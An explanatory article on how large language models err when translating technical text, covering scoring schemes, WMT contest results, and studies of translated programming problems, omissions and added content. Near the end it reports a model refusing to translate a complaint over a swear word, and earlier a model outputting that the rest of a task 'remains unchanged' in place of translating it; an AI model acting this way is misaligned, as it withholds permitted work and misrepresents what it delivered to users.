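# Where large language models fail when translating technical and specialised text, and when human revision is still needed

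## How a language model translates technical text, and how its errors are counted

Machine translation means using a computer program to turn text in one language (the source) into text in another (the target). Researchers began with hand-written rules in the 1950s, moved on to statistics drawn from existing translations, and from the mid-2010s built neural networks only for translation. Large language models, the general-purpose systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have since taken over much of the work. Their translations usually read well, but readers of technical and specialised text, such as software documentation, exam problems, dosage instructions or contracts, act on details, and one lost condition can spoil an otherwise polished page. Many users therefore still pay a person to check the output against the source and correct it, which the industry calls human revision or post-editing.

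### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words, or punctuation marks. The user supplies an instruction, say "Translate into German", followed by the source text. The model takes in both as one sequence and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that marks the end. If x stands for the instruction and the source, and y₁ to yₙ for the target tokens, the probability of the whole translation is a product:

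P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each factor depends on the source and on all the target text so far, but none measures whether every source phrase has a counterpart in the target. If the model skips a subordinate clause and the sentence is still good German, the tokens that follow can all be highly probable, and someone reading only the German won't notice the omission. The model also tends to repeat its early choices. If it picks the wrong word for a technical term in the first paragraph, that word is part of its input when it writes the second.

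Many recent models write some reasoning before translating, which costs more and seems to help. The clearest price comparison comes from the field's main yearly contest, run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning switched on, produced 16.4 million tokens for about $251, while GPT-4.1 did the same job in 3.5 million tokens for about $32.

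The older, dedicated neural systems also produce text token by token. Most have an encoder, which turns the source sentence into a set of numerical vectors, and a decoder, which uses those vectors at every step to generate the translation. Developers train these systems mainly on pairs of source and target sentences, whereas a language model learns mostly from ordinary text in many languages. For technical documents, two practical differences matter more than the architecture. The older systems usually translate one sentence at a time, so they can't use a definition given three paragraphs earlier. They also can't take free-form instructions such as "leave the variable names alone", although commercial services offer partial substitutes such as glossaries (lists of source terms with their required translations). DeepL and eTranslation, the European Commission's service, represent the older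 systems in much of the evidence on technical text. DeepL introduced its own language model in 2024, so interpreting a DeepL result requires knowing its date.

A language model can translate a whole document at once, but in 2025 this did not always work. The WMT25 organisers asked each model to translate full documents and switched to single paragraphs when the output lost the paragraph breaks or the model failed in some other way. GPT-4.1 translated 97.1% of the material as whole documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro 95.1%, Claude 4 67.5%, DeepSeek-V3 57.2%, and the small Llama 3.1 8B 27.1%. Some small models also copied long stretches of the English source into the translation.

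### What to translate, what to leave alone, what to adapt

Technical documents mix text for people with text for machines. Here is a short programming problem, invented for the purpose, that someone wants in German:

> A cart carries at most 1,250.5 kg. A "run" is one journey of the cart with one or two crates. Read the crate weights from `crates.txt` into the list `weights` and print the smallest number of runs that moves every crate. If a crate is too heavy for the cart, print `IMPOSSIBLE`.
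>
> Sample input: `400 900.5 300`
>
> Sample output: `2`

The translator has to put the prose, the captions "Sample input" and "Sample output", and the terms "run" and "list" into German. The file name, the variable name, the sample data and the word `IMPOSSIBLE` must stay unchanged. `IMPOSSIBLE` stays in English, even though it is an ordinary word, because a grading program will compare the output letter by letter and reject `UNMÖGLICH`.

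Some items have to be adapted to German conventions. German uses a comma for decimals and a point for thousands, so the cart's limit becomes 1.250,5 kg, and the quotation marks around the German word for "run" change to the German form („Fahrt“). The 900.5 in the sample input, a few lines away, keeps its English decimal point because a program has to read it. The translator can tell which number to convert only from what each one is used for.

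Users can state such rules in the prompt. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on building reference translations for the 2026 WMT contest, describes a prompt for software texts in JSON, a format that pairs fixed keys with readable values. The prompt told the model to translate "the values only, never the keys" and to copy placeholders (tokens that stand in for a count or a name) byte for byte. Another prompt in the paper told the model never to alter numbers, dates or units. That is sensible for sample data but wrong for the cart's limit, because a German reader may well take "1,250 kg" for one and a quarter kilograms.

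### Four kinds of error

An omission is source content that is missing from the target. Suppose the German version defines a run as "one journey of the cart with crates" and drops the limit of two crates. The text is fluent, and the answer to the sample is still 2 because the three crates weigh 1,600.5 kg together and need two journeys anyway, so checking the grammar and the sample would not reveal the error. But with three crates of 100 kg each, the right answer is 2 and the German reader's program prints 1. The omission is a content error, meaning one that changes the problem to be solved.

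A mistranslation changes the meaning, for instance by writing "at least" for "at most". Terminology errors concern words with a fixed technical use. The translator may choose a word for "list" that no German programmer uses, or may call a run "Fahrt" in one sentence and "Lauf" in the next, so that the reader takes them for two different things. Structural errors damage the parts that hold a document together. Examples are the translated `IMPOSSIBLE`, a table that loses a column, and a sample that ends up in the running text.

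### Turning errors into a score

To compare translations, evaluators need to turn such findings into numbers. The usual scheme is MQM, short for Multidimensional Quality Metrics. An annotator reads source and target side by side, marks each error, and gives it a type and a severity. A neutral remark records a preference and costs nothing. A minor error is a blemish that leaves the meaning clear. A major error distorts the meaning or seriously confuses the reader, and a critical one makes the text unusable or dangerous. A common version of the scheme weights these severities 0, 1, 5 and 25 and computes

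score = 100 − (penalty points ÷ source words × 100)

Take a translation of a 150-word problem with five errors:

| Severity | Weight | Errors found | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minor | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Major | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Critical | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| Total | | 5 | 33 |

Thirty-three points in 150 words make a penalty of 22 per 100 words and a score of 78.

The weights are a convention that not all evaluators follow. *In the Blind* uses 1, 5 and 10 for minor, major and critical errors. With those weights, the same translation gets 18 penalty points and a score of 88. Two MQM scores are comparable only if both teams used the same weights, which is not always easy to check from published figures.

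Averaging penalties over the length of the text is the bigger problem. One critical error carries 25 penalty points, or 5 per 100 words in a 500-word text, so the translation scores 95. Twenty-five clumsy phrases in the same text also give 95, but they only annoy the reader, while a critical error such as the lost two-crate limit makes the exercise impossible to solve as its author intended. The same critical error in a 150-word text would lower the score to about 83, so a long, faultless introduction raises the score of an exercise that still contains a critical error. For technical text, the number of critical errors should therefore be reported separately from the average.

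Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Last Translation Benchmark*, object to percentage scores on similar grounds. They ask what it means for a translation to be 90% or 86% correct, and note that one critical failure can lose a user's trust. They instead attach pass-or-fail rules to each test text. One of their examples is the sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Google Translate all put it into Czech with a feminine word for "nurses", so all three fail the rule. A rule for the cart problem would require the translation to say that a run carries no more than two crates. Someone has to write such rules by hand for every text, which is practical for a benchmark or an exam but impractical for a stream of manuals.

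Human scores are also noisy. For *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on the Chinese company Tencent's translation models, the Tencent Hunyuan Team asked ten annotators to rate the same 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100. The ten scores for each translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. The annotators rated freely, without MQM's rules, but the spread suggests that a gap of two or three points means little when it rests on one person's judgement.

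### Where machine translation stands

The 2025 WMT contest covered 60 systems, and all but one of the outside entries used a language model. For about half of the 30 language pairs, human annotators marked errors in the output. In most of these pairs, they rated each error minor or major, with no "critical" level, and then scored the passage from 0 to 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, winning in 14 language pairs. Human translations reached the top group, those statistically indistinguishable from the best, in only six of 15 pairs. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reported that human translations reached the top group in seven of 11 pairs the year before, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the strongest system in nine.

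The human translation alone ranked first for English to Icelandic, 20 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it also ranked first alone for Japanese. Even the best system in a language pair often scored 90 or below on a passage. The human translations came from various agencies and may have varied in quality, so it is too early to conclude that machines now translate better than people.

The older services DeepL, Google Translate and Yandex scored below large language models on every task, according to Dranch (2025) in *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark*. The official findings, which Dranch co-authored, list the online services only under code names, so identifying them relies on Dranch's account.

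For the 2026 round, held in Budapest on 28 and 29 October, WMT (2026) announced tests with glossaries and with structured files such as JSON, HTML and CSV. It also planned to have human annotators judge every system, apart from any broken outliers. Kim, Park and Kim ranked the systems automatically in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), and GPT-5.5 and two contest entries, Wayfinder and Lumen, came near the top. Machine translations revised by a person ranked best, with a mean rank of 1.3, while human translations from scratch had a mean rank of 13.3. The WMT25 findings give a reason for caution about this automatic ranking. That year, a system built on a Tencent model came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human annotators then placed it considerably lower.

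Very little of this material is technical. The 2025 organisers deliberately chose texts that annotators could judge without subject knowledge: news, fiction, social media posts and video transcripts. The closest to specialised text was about 9,000 words of Czech exercises for elementary-school pupils, in subjects including chemistry and geography. The 2026 round included software texts, but *In the Blind* describes these as interface content, with strings for buttons and labels.

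*Hy-MT3* has the most recent scores by subject, based on 500 real-world samples each from technology, medicine and law. The first column covers WMT26 texts in 20 language pairs.

| System | WMT26 texts | Technology | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (reasoning on) | 92.6 | 94.9 | 94.6 | 95.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 89.5 | 92.7 | 93.3 | 93.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.2 | 92.2 | 92.0 | 93.4 |
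| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.1 | 90.9 | 92.2 | 91.8 |
| Hy-MT3-30B-A3B | 85.6 | 92.6 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| Microsoft Translator | 66.5 | – | – | – |

Two language models scored the translations. One was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which also ranked first, so its ranking is hard to trust. The judges compared the WMT26 translations with a reference translation but had none for the three subjects, so the first column does not show that technical text is easier. Within the subject test, most systems scored at or slightly above their overall averages in technology, medicine and law.

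In the same test, Hy-MT3-30B-A3B averaged 91.3 across all subjects, yet the judges found at least one mistranslation in 31.8% of its outputs, a terminology error in 17.9%, and an omission or addition in 5.5%. Its predecessor, Hy-MT2-30B-A3B, averaged 83.6, with mistranslations in 56.0% of its outputs, terminology errors in 28.3%, and omissions or additions in 21.2%.

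## Programming and algorithm problems

In an informatics olympiad, school students write programs to solve tasks. A grading system runs each program on hidden test data and gives points for correct output. The task description usually contains a short story, definitions, the exact format of input and output, limits on the size of the numbers, and a few samples with explanations. If a translator gets one definition wrong, a contestant can correctly solve a different problem and score nothing.

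In January 2025, Adrian Marius Dumitran and colleagues published a detailed study of the errors language models make when translating programming and algorithm problems from Romanian into English. Earlier work had suggested that models are worse at solving Romanian mathematics and computing problems after translation into English. Dumitran's team argued that a strong translation model and a good prompt can prevent this decline.

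### Forty-four problems from Romanian into English

The team had several models translate 44 olympiad problems, including GPT-4o, the small Llama 3.1 8B and a Gemini model. They also varied the temperature, which controls how often a model picks something other than the most probable next token. At a temperature of zero, a model gives nearly the same translation every time. GPT-4o then solved each version five times, because its programs also vary between runs. The reported comparison covers 38 of the 44 problems.

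| Version given to GPT-4o to solve | Score |
|---|---|
| Romanian original | 55.1 |
| English, translated by GPT-4o | 58.8 |
| English, translated by Llama 3.1 8B | about 52 |
| English, translated by Gemini | 45.1 |

At face value, the problems are slightly easier to solve in GPT-4o's English translations than in Romanian, while scores fall by about three points with Llama's translations and ten with Gemini's. Surprisingly, Llama beats Gemini by about seven points despite being small enough to run on a laptop. Differences in the quality of their English are unlikely to explain this gap. A coarser fault, such as missing parts or a broken layout, may have lowered Gemini's score, but the scores alone can't show whether this happened.

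### What the errors do to a problem

The team also examined the texts themselves and found errors of very different weight.

One error was dropping "square" from "square matrix". A problem about a square matrix often gives one number, n, followed by n rows of n numbers. Without "square", the reader doesn't know how long each row is, and a question about the diagonal from corner to corner may not make sense. The omission is harmless if the input section says there are n rows and n columns, so whether it counts as a content error depends on the rest of the problem.

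The Romanian word "şir" appeared in English as "sequence", "string" or "array", all of which can be right. A "şir de numere" is a sequence of numbers, which most programmers would store in an array, and a "şir de caractere" is a string, a piece of text. Writing "array" for "sequence" rarely causes problems, but calling a sequence of numbers a "string" can, because programs treat text and numbers differently. For example, 12, 7 and 30 are sorted as 7, 12, 30 if they are stored as numbers, but as 12, 30, 7 if they are stored as text, because a computer compares text character by character and "1" and "3" come before "7".

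Two terms built on the same idea are more dangerous. A subarray is a run of neighbouring elements. A subsequence keeps the order of the elements but may skip some of them. Romanian programmers call a run of neighbours a "subsecvenţă" and a selection with gaps a "subşir", so the Romanian word that looks like "subsequence" means "subarray". Suppose a problem asks for the largest sum that a contestant can get from a non-empty "subsecvenţă" of an array:

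| Array | Largest sum of a subarray | Largest sum of a subsequence |
|---|---|---|
| 4, −6, 5 | 5 | 9 |
| 4, 6, 5 | 15 | 15 |

In the first array, a subarray that contains both 4 and 5 must also contain −6, which brings the sum down to 3, so the best choice is 5 alone. A subsequence can skip the −6 and reach 9. In the second array, all numbers are positive, so both readings give 15, and a sample like this one would not reveal the mistake. The translation error also changes how hard the problem is. The subsequence version only requires adding up the positive numbers (or taking the largest number if there are none), while the subarray version requires finding the best place to start and stop, a standard exercise in algorithm design.

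The team's list also includes "rectiliniu", which ordinarily means "in a straight line" in Romanian, as in the physics term for straight-line motion. In computational geometry, however, a path described in English as "rectilinear" can turn corners as long as each segment is parallel to an axis. The straight line from (0, 0) to (3, 4) is 5 units long, while a rectilinear path in this sense is at least 7. A translator can't choose the correct English word from a dictionary alone, because the choice depends on what the problem asks the contestant to compute.

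Every model left out table columns and explanations. Romanian olympiad problems usually print their samples in a table with columns for input, output and explanation. A missing explanation doesn't formally change the task, but contestants use explanations to check that they have understood a definition. For the array 4, −6, 5, a note that the best choice is the single element 5 would have shown at once that "subsecvenţă" was mistranslated. The first prompt was partly responsible for these gaps because it told the models to leave the examples untranslated. A model following this instruction might easily apply it to the explanations next to the examples as well.

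The team also found faulty quotation marks and symbols. Such faults range from cosmetic to serious. Romanian opens quotations with a low mark („), which merely looks foreign if it is left in an English sentence. Typographic quotation marks in code can stop the program from running. A damaged comparison sign is worse. If "n ≤ 1000" becomes "n < 1000", a contestant may reserve space for only 999 numbers, and the program may fail on the largest test.

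One model translated part of a task and then wrote that the rest "remains unchanged". Anyone who opens the file will notice the missing text, but a script that sends translations straight to a website will publish the incomplete version unless someone has programmed it to check for missing sections.

### Fixed terms and format rules

After this first round, the team wrote a more detailed prompt with a glossary of technical terms and rules for the output format. With a glossary, the model no longer has to choose between "sequence", "string" and "array" in each new problem, which is the choice that went wrong with "şir". A glossary has to contain phrases as well as single words. Translating every "şir" as "sequence" would produce "sequence of characters", which is understandable but isn't the term English-speaking programmers use for a string.

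The team says the new prompt's output was nearly flawless, and it may well have been, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the prompt. For the later run, the team also changed the input to Markdown, a plain-text format that marks headings, code and tables with ordinary characters. Markdown separates table columns with vertical bars, so the model receives the column borders as text. This alone could have preserved some of the columns that were lost before. To separate the two effects, the team would have had to run the old prompt on the Markdown files as well. Some of the gain may also have come from dropping or correcting the instruction about examples.

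The team gave no error counts for either prompt, which makes "nearly flawless" hard to interpret. A drop from 200 errors to three would be a much larger improvement than a drop from ten to three. The sample is also so small that even if a reviser found no serious error in 44 translations, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%, or one problem in fifteen (the usual 95% upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases). That rate could be acceptable for a teacher's practice material, but not for an olympiad with six problems.

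Some of the corrections are debatable too. "Array" and "sequence" are often interchangeable, and the right word for "rectiliniu" depends on the problem. A larger and more recent collection shows the same difficulty. In *Large Language Models for Code Generation from Multilingual Prompts*, Afrin, Midolo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 translate 460 Python and Java tasks into Chinese, Hindi, Spanish and Italian. Native speakers with a background in software engineering then revised every translation. They corrected mistranslated terms, put quotation marks around English words that had to stay in English, and deleted code or context that GPT-4 had added.

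In two of their examples, Afrin and colleagues thought GPT-4 should have left a word in English. It had translated "Decorator", a construct that wraps one piece of code in another, into Italian as "Decoratore", and the "key" of a dictionary, the label under which a program stores a value, into Spanish as "clave". Yet "clave" is a common word for this in Spanish programming texts, and Italian programmers do write "decoratore". Afrin and colleagues wanted prompts that sound like those a developer would type, which is reasonable for their purpose, but someone writing a Spanish textbook might prefer "clave". An error count that includes such cases partly measures the reviser's taste, so a count is most useful if it separates them from errors like "subsequence" for "subarray".

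Unrequested additions are the more worrying part of Afrin and colleagues' list. Dumitran's team mainly found omissions, but an added hint or line of code can also change an exercise, for instance by giving away part of the solution. Afrin and colleagues don't report how often such additions occurred.

Revising every translation by hand is expensive, and some teams have tried to pick out the weak ones automatically. For *3LM* (2025), a set of Arabic tests for language models, the developers used GPT-4o to translate two collections of short Python tasks into Arabic and then back into English. In one collection, they translated only the descriptions and left the variable names and test cases unchanged. They compared each back-translation with the original using ROUGE-L, a similarity score based on the longest series of words that both texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. They sent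 translations that scored below 0.85 in one collection or 0.80 in the other to an Arabic-speaking Python programmer.

Comparing the back-translation with the original should catch a missing paragraph, but it's a weak defence against the errors in the Romanian problems. If a 60-word description loses the word "square" in Arabic and is otherwise perfect, the back-translation has 59 words, all of them in the original and in the right order, which gives a similarity of about 0.99. The text would pass without anyone reading it.

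### How much the scores can show

The best-known result from the Romanian study is probably the 58.8 for GPT-4o's translations, against 55.1 for the originals. For several reasons, this difference doesn't show that the English versions are better than the Romanian ones, or even that nothing important is missing from them.

The team compared the best of many translations with a single original. If five sets of translations were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of three points, the best of the five would score about 3.5 points above the true level on average. These figures are invented, but they show that picking a winner after the fact can produce a gap as large as the one the team found. It would be fairer to choose the best model and temperature on one group of problems and then compare it with the Romanian originals on another.

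Thirty-eight problems are also very few. On a scale from 0 to 100, one problem that goes from nothing to full marks moves the average by 2.6 points. Mykhalko, Mitsa and colleagues (2026), in the journal *Olympiads in Informatics*, tested GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.4 on 300 problems, 100 at each of three difficulty levels, from Eolymp, a platform that offers each problem in both Ukrainian and English. GPT-4o's average at each level had a standard error of roughly 2.5 to 4 points. With 38 problems instead of 100, that would grow to between 4 and 7 points. The Romanian comparison reduces part of this noise by using the same problems in both languages and having GPT-4o solve each version five times. Even so, the gap of 3.7 points could still be noise, though Gemini's deficit of 10 points is less likely to be.

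The Eolymp results also suggest that the language of an olympiad problem may matter little to a strong model. Writing programs in C++, GPT-5.4 fully solved 120 of the 300 problems from the Ukrainian text and 114 from the English. In Python, it solved 106 and 102. Mykhalko and colleagues found no significant difference between the languages for either model. They took both versions from the platform, so the results don't test machine translation, but they are a useful baseline. If a model does much worse on a translation than on the original, the change of language alone is probably not the reason.

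Another concern is that GPT-4o both translated the problems and solved them. It may choose wording that makes them easier for it to solve, or correctly interpret odd wording that would confuse a student. This is plausible, but *MateInfoUB* (Dumitran, Moroianu and Bucă, 2025) provides some evidence against it as a general rule. The study used 100 multiple-choice questions from a computing contest that also serves as an entrance exam for the University of Bucharest. Gemini 2.0 Flash translated them from Romanian into English under strict instructions to stay word for word, and people checked the result. When the same model answered the questions, it scored 55% in Romanian and 50% in its own English translation.

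Among the other models in that test, an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 86% to 84%, while DeepSeek-V3 rose from 55% to 61% and DeepSeek-R1 from 37% to 52%. R1's gain is suspect because many of its answers exceeded the length limit and were counted as wrong. The six models averaged 52% in Romanian and 54% in English. The team suggested that word-for-word translation may have made the questions somewhat less clear. They also noted that the Romanian questions had been public for years and may have been in the models' training data, whereas the English versions were new.

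The same could apply to the olympiad problems. If GPT-4o had seen the Romanian texts before, its scores on the originals would be inflated, and the English translations may be better than their scores suggest. The known biases therefore don't all skew the results in the same direction. A cautious reading is that GPT-4o's translations kept enough of most problems for GPT-4o to solve them about as well as the originals. That is a good result for a 2024 model, but it doesn't show whether a student would have understood every sentence.

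### Google, DeepL and GPT-4o on the same contest problems

In September 2026, Tokumasu, Kondo and colleagues published a much larger comparison, *A Study on the Impact of Natural Language Differences in Prompts*. It used 756 problems from AtCoder, a Japanese contest platform that publishes its problems in both Japanese and English. Google Translate, DeepL and GPT-4o translated the problems, with no human correction, and several models then tried to solve the translated versions. A problem counted as solved only if the program passed every test. The researchers ran each condition five times and took the median.

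The researchers mostly compare the score after translation with the score in the source language, but that difference also depends on how well the model solving the problems works in each language. For example, o3-mini solved 63.5% of the hardest problems in Japanese, 51.3% after GPT-4o had translated them into English, and 50.3% in AtCoder's own English version. The drop after translation therefore comes almost entirely from o3-mini doing better in Japanese. Comparing each translation with the official version in the same language is a better way to judge the translators. The table below does this with the published medians, averaged over the four difficulty levels.

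| Direction | Solver | Official version in the target language | Google Translate | DeepL | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese to English | GPT-4o | 76.5% | 74.5% | 72.0% | 76.5% |
| Japanese to English | o3-mini | 74.5% | 72.2% | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Japanese to English | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.0% | 64.9% | 59.8% | 62.9% |
| English to Japanese | GPT-4o | 76.3% | 70.8% | 63.8% | 76.9% |
| English to Japanese | o3-mini | 82.4% | 72.0% | 66.9% | 80.7% |
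| English to Japanese | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.5% | 53.5% | 48.6% | 47.6% |

With GPT-4o or o3-mini as the solver, GPT-4o's translations lower scores by at most 1.7 points, whether into English or Japanese. Because o3-mini didn't produce the translations, this result doesn't depend on GPT-4o solving problems it translated itself. DeepL's translations lower scores by about four points into English and 13 to 15 points into Japanese, and Google Translate's losses fall in between. Tokumasu and colleagues conclude that the choice of tool makes little difference. That fits their results for LeetCode, another contest platform, but is hard to reconcile with these figures for AtCoder.

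Missing text probably contributed to DeepL's losses. In a separate part of the project, the researchers used DeepL to draft Chinese and Japanese versions of problems that lacked them, and noticed that it sometimes skipped parts of the text. Native speakers corrected the drafts. To keep the corrections consistent, the researchers listed the types of error they found, adding to the list until 50 problems in a row produced no new types. They don't report how many problems had missing text, so we can't tell how much of the 13 to 15 points it explains.

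Poor translation alone can't explain the losses of 15 to 33 points in the DeepSeek-V3.2 rows if all three solvers received the same texts, because GPT-4o and o3-mini did not show similar losses. In a further test in the same paper, DeepL translated the AtCoder problems into Bulgarian, and no native speaker checked the translations. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved about 80% of them, as many as in official English, while GPT-4o solved about 18%. Differences of this size between solvers probably reflect how each model handled the language or the set-up of the run, so they should not be included in an estimate of translation quality.

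Tokumasu and colleagues suspect that long stories make translated problems harder. AtCoder problems have a median of 12 sentences, compared with five on LeetCode, and many include named characters and details that don't matter for the solution. In a sample of 50 difficult AtCoder problems, 37 had at least one of these features. The researchers attributed 20 of DeepSeek-V3.2's failures in a set of 50 failed story problems to the story.

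In one of these problems, a cake is cut into 16 slices, and the program must determine whether two people can have A and B slices if neither may take two adjacent slices. The answer is yes if neither wants more than eight. The model's program also required that at most eight slices be left over, as if a third person were taking them. If each person wants one slice, 14 are left over, and the program wrongly outputs no. The model misread a clear text, and a better translation would not necessarily have prevented the error.

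The evidence is too thin to show whether stories in programming problems cause more translation errors. Only 13 of the 50 sampled AtCoder problems had no story, and the results were inconsistent. After DeepL translated the problems into English, models solved 17.6% of those with a story and 30.8% of those without. After it translated them into Japanese, models solved 35.1% of those with a story and 19.2% of those without. Long stories do give a translator more chances to lose a condition, so it's sensible to check them more carefully.

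On LeetCode, translation often seemed to help. GPT-4o solved 75.0% of the 16 easy problems in the original English and 93.8% after translating them from Chinese into English, a difference of three problems. Translation through Chinese is unlikely to have improved the English, so the gain may be due to chance, which makes it a useful comparison for the 58.8 in the Romanian study.

The models that did the translating in these studies are now old. Afrin's study used GPT-4, from 2023, and the others mostly used GPT-4o, from 2024, or Gemini 2.0 Flash, from early 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 are newer, but the studies used them only to solve problems, not to translate them. The 2026 models described earlier score above 90 on technology texts in Tencent's test, so they probably make fewer of these mistakes, but none of these studies checked whether they still mistranslate "subsecvenţă" as "subsequence".

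## Text left out and text made up

A language model can leave out part of any text it translates, as happened with the explanations and table columns in the olympiad problems. It can also add material that is not in the source.

### How text disappears

The simplest cause of missing text is that many models can accept far more text than they can produce in one reply. Qwen2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, accepts 131,072 tokens but produces at most 8,192, as Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) note in *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents*. A translation is roughly as long as its source, so the translation of a 20,000-token manual won't fit. The output then breaks off, often in mid-sentence. Readers who reach the last line will notice, unless the break falls at the end of a section. Long texts can exceed larger limits too. In *When Do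 Agents Help?* (2026), a study of matching classical texts with their English translations, the model had to copy out the whole English text, and one request used up an allowance of 65,536 tokens.

A model can also produce its end marker too soon, well below the limit. The last sentence is then complete, so the reader takes the last translated section for the end of the document.

Condensing is harder to spot because the text still has a proper beginning and end. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), who built the *LaTeXTrans* system for scientific papers, warn that models given a lot of text at once tend to capture the overall meaning but lose individual sentences. A paragraph of eight sentences may come back as six that read well, and a single skipped sentence is usually even harder to notice. If a missing sentence said that a test is valid only for dry samples, the reader would see no sign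 that the condition had been left out.

Models may omit repeated lines because they look redundant. A repair manual may print "Disconnect the power supply" before each of three procedures. If the model drops the second and third warnings as duplicates, a technician who opens the translation at the third procedure won't see the warning. The closest evidence on repetition comes from Buddhist scriptures in Pali, whose editors often abbreviate recurring formulas. *From Outliers to Errors* (Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso, 2026) attributed 71 of 338 errors to models' failure to handle such abbreviations properly. This is a related weakness, but the figure doesn't show how often models delete repeated lines that the source prints in full.

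The smallest omissions are single words such as "not", "only" or the "square" in "square matrix". The sentence stays grammatical, but its meaning changes.

### How often models leave text out

The Pali study is also one of the few to test models from 2026. In May, Metzger and colleagues had Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate 1,700 short passages into English, with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. They compared these with three published human translations. A panel of three other language models then judged the 1,203 outputs that differed most from the human versions.

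The panel found 169 major errors, defined as those that would mislead a reader. The largest group was missing or cut-off text, with 52 cases. Grok 4.3 produced 48 of these, affecting 2.8% of its passages, while the other three models together produced four in 5,100 translations. Another 18 major errors involved negation, though some of those may be mistranslations rather than dropped words.

The real numbers are probably somewhat higher, because the panel didn't see the translations that stayed close to the human ones, and in a trial it recognised only 10 of the 15 major errors one researcher had identified. The gap between Grok and the other three models is large enough to suggest that the choice of model matters a great deal. The passages had a median length of only 34 words, so the good results of those three models may not carry over to long documents.

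For somewhat longer texts, professional translators marked what was missing from the English–German and Japanese–Chinese output of systems in the 2024 WMT contest. *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints* (Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich, 2026) reports that the missing text amounted to 0.2% of the characters in one pair and 1.1% in the other. In a contract of 10,000 characters, those rates would mean 20 to 110 missing characters, from a few words to a full sentence, and whether that mattered would depend on which words were missing.

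Wang, Ding and colleagues used a program that matches source and target sentences to check translations of whole books. They found that many open-weight models omit and invent sharply more sentences as the input grows. These models failed at lengths their developers say they can handle.

The language also matters. *AFRIDOC-MT* (2025) compares the length of five models' translations of ten-sentence texts with that of human translations in a set of African languages. The outputs had 73% of the expected length at the lower end (the tenth percentile) and 550% at the upper end. The higher figure suggests endless repetition or invented text.

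### Whole documents or smaller pieces

The obvious remedy for omissions is to split the document into sentences and translate them separately. *Beyond the Sentence* (2025), a survey of the field, names untranslated sentences as a main problem of translating a document whole. Software that sends each sentence separately can require a translation for each one, but the model then lacks the context to determine what "it" refers to or which term it used a page earlier.

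Hu, Vamvas and Sennrich (2025) tested a compromise in *Source-primed Multi-turn Conversation Helps Large Language Models Translate Documents*. They sent the paragraphs one at a time within a single conversation, so the model had the earlier paragraphs and its own translations of them as context. In a second version, they also supplied the whole source text at the start. The table shows average scores from COMET, a program trained to imitate human ratings, on texts from the 2024 WMT contest.

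| Procedure | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each paragraph on its own | 83.0 | 76.4 | 70.4 |
| Paragraphs in one conversation | 84.3 | 78.4 | 72.4 |
| The same, with the whole source first | 84.4 | 79.0 | 74.2 |

Context helped all three models, and the weakest one most. COMET could not score whole documents translated in one go, because their paragraphs did not line up with the source. On the ten longest documents, these translations were clearly shorter than the human ones, while both paragraph-based methods largely avoided the shortfall. GPT-4o-mini had similar BLEU scores for whole documents (32.0) and separate paragraphs (31.8). BLEU counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference, and an average score can easily stay high when a few long documents are each missing a page.

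The contest included exercises for Czech pupils, to be translated into Ukrainian. Llama's BLEU score on these rose from 26.1 to 30.3 when it was given the earlier paragraphs, the largest gain among eight types of text. Hu and colleagues attribute the gain to the short segments in exercises, which are often ambiguous on their own. Captions and table headings in a technical manual are often ambiguous for the same reason. For social media posts, however, the score fell by two points when the earlier paragraphs were included.

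The pieces don't have to be single paragraphs. In *Doc2FRC*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) cut transcripts of talks into chunks of 256 to 512 tokens, using an algorithm that avoids a short leftover at the end. For translations from English into six languages, Qwen2.5 7B's BLEU score was 25.9 with whole talks and 30.0 with chunks. In the opposite direction, chunks made almost no difference (35.5 and 35.4). The newest models probably need chunking less, though even the strongest systems in the 2025 contest sometimes failed on whole documents.

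### Text made up

Researchers usually call invented content a hallucination. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (Vasileva and Sim, 2026) describes examples found during work on Language Weaver, a commercial translation system. Some additions are obvious, such as one word repeated hundreds of times or an opening like "Sure! Here is a possible translation in Italian:". In another case, the output was a refusal to translate a complaint about a computer file because it contained a swear word, with an offer to translate a politer version. When a different model was asked to put "1/3" into Japanese, its output included both a comment that a fraction needs no translation and a translation.

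Small additions that fit the topic are more dangerous. An English sentence mentioned "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" without naming a country, and the Dutch translation attributed the programme to North Korea. A Dutch reader would notice nothing odd, and a program that compares the overall meaning of two sentences may miss an extra word or two. But a rule against all additions would go too far, because good human translators also add things, such as the full form of an abbreviation that foreign readers won't know.

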